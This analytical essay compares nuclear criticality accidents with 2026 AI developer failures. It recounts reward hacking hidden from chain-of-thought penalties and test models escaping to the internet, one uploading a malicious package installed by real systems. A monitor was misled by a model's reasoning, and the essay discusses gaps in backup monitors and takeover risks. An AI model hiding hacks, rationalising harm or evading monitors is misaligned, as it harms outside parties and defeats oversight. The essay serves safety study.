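Penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut can teach it to hide shortcuts rather than avoid them. Suppose a model gets one point for taking a shortcut, gets nothing for an honest attempt that fails, and loses half a point each time it mentions a shortcut. A model that takes the shortcut and mentions it once scores 0.5, while one that takes it without mentioning it scores 1. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Long quotes on the forum LessWrong, called this kind of training "The Most Forbidden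 Technique". His rule was to train only on a model's final output, and never on whatever people use to find out how the model reached it.

Google broke this rule by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which the company had mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google did not lack the warning, since Anca Dragan was also an author of the 2025 paper. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

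| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model talked about shortcuts much less while apparently taking more of them. If hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, silent hacks roughly quadrupled and openly discussed hacks fell by only about a tenth. Anyone who judged the run by the words in the model's reasoning would have thought cheating had dropped by more than half.

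Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader no longer saw the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The accidental run did not contribute to any production model, and because it was small, the exact figures may not hold for larger runs.

Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several misconfigurations in its production training software caused a fraction of its training runs to use the chain of thought by accident. By the spring of 2026 the company was creating training tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the software and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for various problems. Some flawed tasks still got through, sometimes because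 human reviewers dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms. Anthropic gives no figures for how the accidental training affected its models, so Google's small run is better evidence of the harm such a mistake can do.

### A test environment left open

Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can hack. In a common test known as capture the flag, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. Developers run these tests without the safeguards that normally block hacking, to see what the model is capable of. Safety therefore depends on keeping the test sealed off from the outside world.

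Anthropic bought some of these tests from a company called Irregular. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about it until July.

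OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover incidents in its own tests. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs and suspended its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs. Mayak kept its accidents secret in the 1950s, so they gave American plants no such reason to check their own operations.

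The first search missed some transcripts. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. At least one test had been open to the internet for about six months before anyone noticed, and the January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either. The company then ran an automated search of about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found no other case as serious.

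Anthropic says it could have caught the mistake by testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the runs, or reading the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. None of these checks required a better understanding of AI. Staff relied on a belief about the equipment that they could have tested, as the foreman at Y-12 did when he drained his tanks without looking at the gauges. The company later acknowledged that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment, a single layer of defence that a nuclear plant following the double contingency principle would not have accepted.

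### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developers do not want. The test required an attack, and the models attacked what they described as simulated targets.

Six weeks later, Anthropic revised this view. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concluded that the models had also been misaligned, because they tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

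The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and fifteen real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test this, researchers restarted it from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the environment was real made it more likely to admit that it might do harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

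The other two models Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised its target was real. Anthropic had found this encouraging in July, but the model usually kept going when researchers reran parts of the transcript, so the good outcome may have been luck.

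These findings also show that a chain of thought can mislead a developer even if the developer carefully avoids penalising it. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

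Anthropic also identified a decision that had probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them with early exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible instead of working around the obstacle. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but Anthropic's staff considered it much more usable. The company released that version and now calls removing the exercises a mistake. Unlike the misconfiguration, this was a deliberate choice, made with poor information, including some weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy.

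Anthropic believes that sealing the tests properly would have prevented all four incidents, but this would not have corrected the models' behaviour. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

### New precautions

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and resumed them under stricter rules. Testers must now seal the environment by default and check that it is sealed before each evaluation. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, because a model that cannot reach its intended target often looks for another. The instructions must state which systems the model may attack. A monitor must follow each run and end it if the model goes beyond those systems.

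Anthropic now recommends a small change in wording, from "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet". If someone misconfigured the machine, the old sentence became false and gave the model a reason to treat whatever it found as simulated. The new instruction still applies even if the machine can reach the internet.

Most of these measures are administrative controls, so they depend on people carrying them out every time. Anthropic has also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and installed monitors that block escape attempts, end the run and alert a person. The monitors reliably caught the behaviour when tested on the known incidents, but the test was favourable because the company built them after learning what had gone wrong.

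The newer models have improved but still misbehave. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models. The models also believed, correctly this time, that the environment was fake.

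### Other developers and outside reviewers

Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular described the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a single issue and told all four developers in late July. Anthropic says it was the one that informed Irregular, on 27 July. The breaches became public in stages, and Google was the last to disclose. The four competitors had the same weakness at the same time because they shared a supplier.

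According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models got out in the Hugging Face incident through a previously unknown software vulnerability, whereas the Claude models used a connection that was already open. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of models hacking outsiders.

Security specialists saw little new in how the models got out. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argued that OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents were both essentially containment failures, and that 30-year-old security practices still determine the outcome. He wrote the post the day after Anthropic's first disclosure, before the company concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault.

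In September METR agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. Its findings do not appear to be public yet, but METR has published a broader criticism of Anthropic's procedures. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's discovery that Mythos 5's reasoning could persuade a monitor not to raise the alarm supports that suspicion.

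Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Almost everything else known about these mistakes comes from the companies that made them. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many similar mistakes went unnoticed or unreported, so the published cases cannot show how often such mistakes happen.

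### Procedures without a theory

There is no accepted theory of AI agency that these companies could have ignored. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure why training makes some traits more common, and says that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not show that Mythos 5 would behave so badly, and the company's later investigation found no single root cause. Anthropic calls the field "unsettled science".

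The incidents are therefore evidence that even simple procedures whose purpose everyone understands fail at AI developers. Google's accident comes closest to the nuclear cases, because researchers had correctly predicted that penalising written reasoning would hide misbehaviour. But that prediction covers one effect of one training method, and Anthropic could not have used it to foresee what Mythos 5 would do when a supposedly sealed test turned out to be open.

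## Whether a correct theory of AI agency would be enough

No one has a theory of AI agency, so we can't directly test whether a correct one would be enough. The nuclear accidents are the next best evidence, because they happened to people whose theory of the hazard was correct. How much we can learn from them about AI depends on what the missing theory would do and on how closely an AI system resembles a tank of uranium solution.

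### What the theory would have to predict

Nuclear theory predicts k from a description of a vessel, such as how much uranium it holds and in what shape. A theory of AI agency would predict a system's goals and likely actions from how developers trained it and what situation it is in. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists some of the questions the theory would have to answer: how an AI's thinking will change as it becomes more capable, what drives its behaviour, how the balance between those drives will shift once it can create more extreme options for itself, and how it would change itself if it could.

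Developers would also have to be able to work out from the theory what to measure. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of measurement without theory is the Titan, OceanGate's carbon-fibre submersible, which took customers to the wreck of the Titanic. Sensors recorded sound and strain in the hull. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, the readings showed a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The Titan made a few more deep dives safely before its hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that with a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls, the company might have known which readings were dangerous.

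But OceanGate had also ignored its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, who knew enough to object. In January 2018 he warned that repeated dives could damage the hull, and that monitoring was not enough because the hull could fail in milliseconds. The company fired him. A better theory would have strengthened Lochridge's case, but the managers would still have had to listen to him.

Even with a correct theory of AI agency, developers might have to measure some property of each new model, and an error in that measurement would make their prediction wrong. Fermi similarly knew how a pile would behave but had to measure his own to find out where it would become critical.

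### The argument from the accidents

The case against relying on theory alone has four premises and two conclusions:

1. Specialists understood chain reactions before almost all the criticality accidents, and known physics explains all 22 in processing plants.
2. The accidents happened anyway, usually because people were wrong about what a vessel contained, misjudged the effect of a change, or had no sound procedure or did not follow it.
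3. Therefore, a correct general theory of a hazard is not enough to prevent accidents.
4. A theory of AI agency would be a general theory of this kind. It would predict what a system will do if developers describe the system correctly, but it would not supply the description or make anyone act on the prediction.
5. AI developers also make mistakes about their systems and skip checks.
6. Therefore, a correct theory of AI agency would not be enough to prevent accidents with AI.

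The laboratory errors of 2026 support the premise about AI developers, and *Organizational Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, describes an older example. OpenAI researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text. While tidying the code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training encouraged what it should have discouraged. Overnight the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. Predicting this requires only the simple theory that training makes rewarded behaviour more common. The researchers knew that, but they were wrong about which behaviour they were rewarding.

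"Not enough" is a weak conclusion, because hardly any single measure can make a dangerous industry safe. It would be more useful to know how much of the risk a theory removes, but a list of accidents, which includes only the cases where theory failed to prevent harm, cannot show this. Nobody has counted the cases where theory did prevent harm, such as when a specialist rejected a tank as too wide or physicists stopped building a stack in time.

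The argument also leaves open whether a theory is necessary. The criticality accidents can't settle this, because the specialists already had the general theory of chain reactions. Answering it would require cases in which people handled a hazard without a theory. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test was a surprise because of a gap in the theory. On the other hand, metallurgists before the twentieth century made useful alloys by recording which recipes worked, although they could not predict a metal's crystal structure. Yudkowsky (2026) compares AI laboratories to these metallurgists, and more harshly to alchemists, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) The comparison with metallurgists is limited, however, because they could throw away a bad batch and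 try again.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: understanding comes first

Yudkowsky and Soares think that procedures and inspections cannot save people who lack a deep understanding of what they are handling, a point they also make in their account of the Chicago pile. They think the alarming behaviour that researchers already see in AI is also of little help without that understanding: "Warning signs don't matter much if you don't know how to read them."

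Operators at the nuclear plants who knew little physics survived because they ran when an alarm sounded. Someone who understood the danger had installed the alarm and written the rule to run. This suggests that a procedure can protect people who don't understand a danger, but only if someone else does. That doesn't help with AI if, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, nobody has that understanding yet.

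They do not claim in these works that a theory would be enough. They say of the Chicago pile that "Fermi's understanding proved sufficient; it imaginably might not have", which is a judgement about one experiment. Yudkowsky came closest to a general claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But his imaginary textbook contains simple solutions that have already worked in practice, so it is closer to a manual of safe tank sizes than to an equation for k. And building one aligned system would not by itself stop someone else from building a dangerous one.

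In a 2026 post, Yudkowsky has an imaginary critic accuse him of demanding an ideal theory that is correct on the first try and based on no experience. He replies, "I have never said anything like this."

One of Yudkowsky's main examples is Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe that went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had experience with earlier probes and could test equipment on the ground, but Yudkowsky argues that this was not enough to prevent the failure. The criticality accidents support the same conclusion. They are evidence against the view that developers could relax once they had the theory, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't hold that view.

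### Hendrycks and colleagues: organisations fail anyway

Hendrycks and colleagues use nuclear power to argue that knowledge does not prevent accidents. The theory behind reactors is well understood, and engineers test the components to extremes, but "nuclear accidents still happen." Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to be harder to keep safe because it has no comparable theory and its standards are looser.

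Their remedies are mostly organisational. Staff should treat safety as a goal rather than a constraint, question what looks normal, and ask how an attacker might make a system fail. They recommend the habits of high-reliability organisations but call them "not a panacea". Since some accidents will happen in any complex system, they also want developers to ensure that small ones cannot become catastrophes.

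Their nuclear examples are the power reactors at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Chernobyl's design was also flawed, which makes it harder to tell how much the organisation was to blame. The processing plants are a cleaner test because the neutron physics was right. The plants also help correct their claim that disasters happen even without competitive pressure. They cite the space shuttle Challenger, but they also blame a culture at NASA that put the pace of launches ahead of safety. Pressure to hurry can arise without a rival. At Mayak in 1957 it came from lost production time, and at Tokaimura it came partly from a tap that was inconvenient to use.

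*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies to AI the idea of practical drift, the "slow steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedure" as staff find quicker ways to work. Shortcuts can seem harmless for years, until an unusual job or an emergency requires people to follow the procedure and they are no longer prepared to do so. Tokaimura fits this pattern well, since JCO's workers had taken shortcuts for years before the rare order that led to the accident. Staff could drift from a procedure in the same way even if it were derived from a perfect theory of AI agency.

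It is also hard to tell which organisations could apply such a theory properly. The post *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard* describes a conversation with someone who ranked organisations by how trustworthy they seemed in general, rather than by the skills that safe AI development requires. Louis Slotin's colleagues made a similar mistake when they trusted his general judgment instead of questioning his method.

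### Christiano and Marks: smaller failures can teach

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, expects experiments to provide much of the knowledge that Yudkowsky and Soares would seek from theory. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, the first time a failure would be irreversible. He also concedes that solving a scientific problem without learning from failures would be "incredibly hard". But he thinks that "we will be able to learn a lot about alignment from experiments" before that try.

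Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, set out a similar view in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 post. Marks thinks each level of AI capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that this chance is "importantly sensitive to preparation that we do in advance using less capable AIs". Preparation includes studying weaker systems, strengthening the world's defences and having weaker AIs do alignment research. How much it helps depends on how long developers have, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones.

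The nuclear industry did learn from its failures, and plant accidents became rare. But people can learn from a failure only if they recognise it and report it, which the operators at Mayak in 1953 did not do. The lessons also apply only to similar situations, as the specialists at Chelyabinsk-70 found when they relied on their experience with an earlier assembly.

A correct theory of AI agency would help developers learn by trial mainly by letting them predict how strong systems will behave from tests on weaker ones. Fermi could forecast the critical size from a smaller pile because he knew how the neutron count should grow as the pile approached that size. Without a similar theory for AI, developers have to guess which results from weak systems will still hold for strong ones.

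They may also have less time than Christiano expected in 2022. A commenter quoted in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* says Christiano told them he now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, in which economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This report is second-hand, but a faster takeoff would leave fewer years for experiments with systems too weak to be dangerous.

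### Where the comparison breaks down

**An AI system may recognise a test and behave differently during it.** Inspecting a tank of solution doesn't change its k, except that the inspector's body reflects some neutrons back into the tank. In another comment on Yudkowsky's post, a member of the AI Futures Project, which runs wargames about AI development, compares the problem to a spacecraft with a hidden software setting that is on in every test and off only when astronauts are aboard. Yudkowsky compares it to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

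Backup checks are also less reliable against a system that can look for gaps in them. If two monitors each miss one prohibited action in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss one in a hundred. But a system that understood both monitors could look for actions that neither would catch. Leaks and copying errors at nuclear plants sometimes got past several checks, but nothing was searching for the gaps. In this respect AI is the harder problem, and the theory would have to predict a system that might be responding to its developers' use of the theory.

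**Developers cannot read a model's goals directly.** Plant staff could usually have found out what was in a vessel by sampling it, weighing a container or looking inside. AI developers have an exact record of every number in a model but do not know how to work out its goals from them. A theory of how to do this could do more for AI than nuclear physics did for the plants, because it would also provide a way to measure those goals.

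A misleading instrument can be worse than none. Williams and Yampolskiy cite two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island whose conflicting readings confused the operators. They also describe experiments on people whose brain halves could not share information. The left half confidently gave false explanations for what the right half had done. They therefore advise scepticism when an AI gives a plausible account of its own behaviour. Even a good instrument is useless if no one takes the reading, as the untested sample at Idaho in 1978 showed.

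**A theory might make carelessness less dangerous.** A narrow vessel protects even an operator who knows no physics. The AI equivalent might be a system that keeps accepting correction no matter what its users ask or how badly someone retrains it. Nobody knows how to build one. A theory that showed how would protect people who had never heard of it, but it would not be a general theory like nuclear physics, as the premise assumes.

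The history of narrow vessels suggests that this would take time and money, since Soviet plants were still replacing wide vessels in the 1960s. People can also bypass a safe design, as they did at Y-12. Similarly, an owner who could freely alter an AI system might remove the property that made it safe.

**An aligned system could follow the procedures itself.** Unlike plutonium, an aligned AI could warn people of danger, and it could compare every log with every gauge without becoming less careful over time. It might have caught most of the errors behind the plant accidents. But it could not protect developers from mistakes they made while building it. Copies of one model would also share its blind spots, so a hundred copies would not provide a hundred independent checks.

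People would have to heed the warnings, too. The commenter from the AI Futures Project says that in several wargames the simulated AIs told company leaders that they could not reliably align the next models and needed more time. The players running the companies overruled them for fear of falling behind. Wargames are weak evidence of what real executives would do, but OceanGate's treatment of Lochridge is a real example of a company disregarding a warning.

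**Some developers might ignore the theory.** Carelessness at a nuclear plant mostly endangered the plant's own workers. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, safety would depend on the least careful developer able to build one. Suppose, for illustration, that ten such developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a theory cuts this to 0.1% for those who use it. If all ten use it, the total risk is about 1%. If one does not, the total is about 11%, nearly all of it from that developer. A theory might therefore need enforcement to be of much use.

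### If nobody can recover from the first accident

Criticality accidents were terrible for those close to them, but the damage was local, and the victims' colleagues could study what had happened and change the equipment. If people permanently lost control to an AI system, they would not get the chance to learn from the failure and fix its cause.

An accident rate that an industry can tolerate when accidents are local may be far too high when the first one is irreversible. If accidents happen independently at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in t years is:

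P = 1 − e^(−λt)

McLaughlin and colleagues give a rate of one accident in ten years for the later, safer period. At that rate, λt is 1 over a decade, and the chance of at least one accident is about 63%. The table also includes the rate from their full list, one accident in six years.

| Average rate | Chance of at least one in 10 years | Chance of none in 27 years |
|---|---|---|
| One in 6 years | 81% | 1% |
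| One in 10 years | 63% | 7% |
| One in 100 years | 10% | 76% |
| One in 1,000 years | 1% | 97% |

To get the risk over a decade down to 1%, the accident rate would have to be one in 1,000 years, a hundred times lower than one in ten years. Experience could not confirm such a low rate in time. The world has gone about 27 years since Tokaimura without a reported criticality accident, which would be likely whether the rate was one in 1,000 years or one in 100. The difference between those rates matters a great deal if an accident is irreversible. Developers would need another reason to believe that the risk was low, such as a well-tested theory or a design that did not depend on careful staff.

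The length of the dangerous period also matters. Williams and Yampolskiy quote a reply to the claim that accidents in complex systems are inevitable: "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the wait for an accident is much longer than the system's life. If accidents happen once every ten years on average, there is still a 26% chance of at least one in three years. If they happen once every 1,000 years, the chance is 0.3%.

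### The dispute over irretrievability

Yudkowsky argues in his 2026 post that clever methods of correction do not make an irreversible project reversible. His first example is Viking 1, a lander that had been working on Mars for six years when NASA sent it new software to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so NASA could no longer send the lander commands to correct the mistake. The operators at Sarov in 1997 were in a similar position when the reaction continued even though their safety system had worked as designed.

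He thinks AI developers face the same difficulty because any experiment that humanity is sure to survive must use a system too weak to take over. The lessons have to hold for stronger systems in different conditions. Gradual progress might not help. The German army took days to cross the Ardennes forest in 1940, but that was not enough time for France to rebuild its fortifications, the Maginot Line.

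Joe Carlsmith addressed much of this two years earlier in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). He wrote that "you do still get to learn from non-existential failures", for example by catching an AI that tries to take over and fails. People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, because they have practised in similar conditions with less at stake. He argues that whether AI developers can learn enough in this way is a separate question from whether they will face a first critical try.

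Carlsmith also asks whether such a moment has to come. He defines it as the first point at which AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Developers might avoid giving any single system that much power by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Preventing AIs from having that power collectively would be harder, because people would probably rely on some AIs to restrain others. Stopping them from communicating might not be enough, because many could seek power separately at around the same time. Similarly, narrow vessels that are safe individually can become unsafe when many are placed close together.

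Yudkowsky answers that a plan for several superintelligences to keep one another in check is another thing people would have to get right the first time. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the plan removes the danger, but it is weaker against Carlsmith, who says only that some critical tries may be avoidable and does not assume the plan will work.

Marks accepts that there will be critical tries, but he says the post does not change his mind because it does not show how useful work with weaker AIs will be. Yudkowsky allows that people can learn from weaker systems but denies that they will learn enough. NASA had likewise learned a lot from earlier probes, but not enough to save Mars Observer. Marks and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mostly about how much people will learn from weaker AIs.

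Suppose AI passes through five levels of capability, each with a 10% chance of irreversible catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If preparation halves the risk at every level, the total falls to about 23%. Marks would be right that preparation had made a large difference, but the remaining risk would still be intolerable, as Yudkowsky argues. The AI Futures commenter starts from a guess that each critical try has a one in three chance of failure, which gives a 56% chance of at least one failure in two tries. He thinks the chance of failure is 80 or 90% if companies continue to race, because of their haste, secrecy, optimism and poor understanding of AI, but neither his figures nor those in the example come from measurement.

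Yudkowsky's examples show that good theory and long experience can fall short, but they also cannot show how often, since he chose them because they were failures. Viking 1 was also NASA's first Mars lander, and it landed safely and worked for years beyond its planned mission. Still, the uncertainty is a bigger problem for those who want to go ahead, because if lessons from weaker systems don't carry over, people may discover this only after an irreversible failure.

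The AI Futures commenter suggests two ways to make a first critical try less dangerous. Developers could rehearse it in tests that the AI cannot tell from the real thing, so that the real attempt is no longer the first. They could also add enough monitoring and backup to survive a failure, which would make the attempt less than critical. Los Alamos took the second approach when it moved its experimenters a quarter of a mile from the assemblies. They still made mistakes, but could survive them. To get the same protection from an AI system, people would have to be able to shut it down and replace it even after it had done the worst it could. This is harder to guarantee the more capable the system is.
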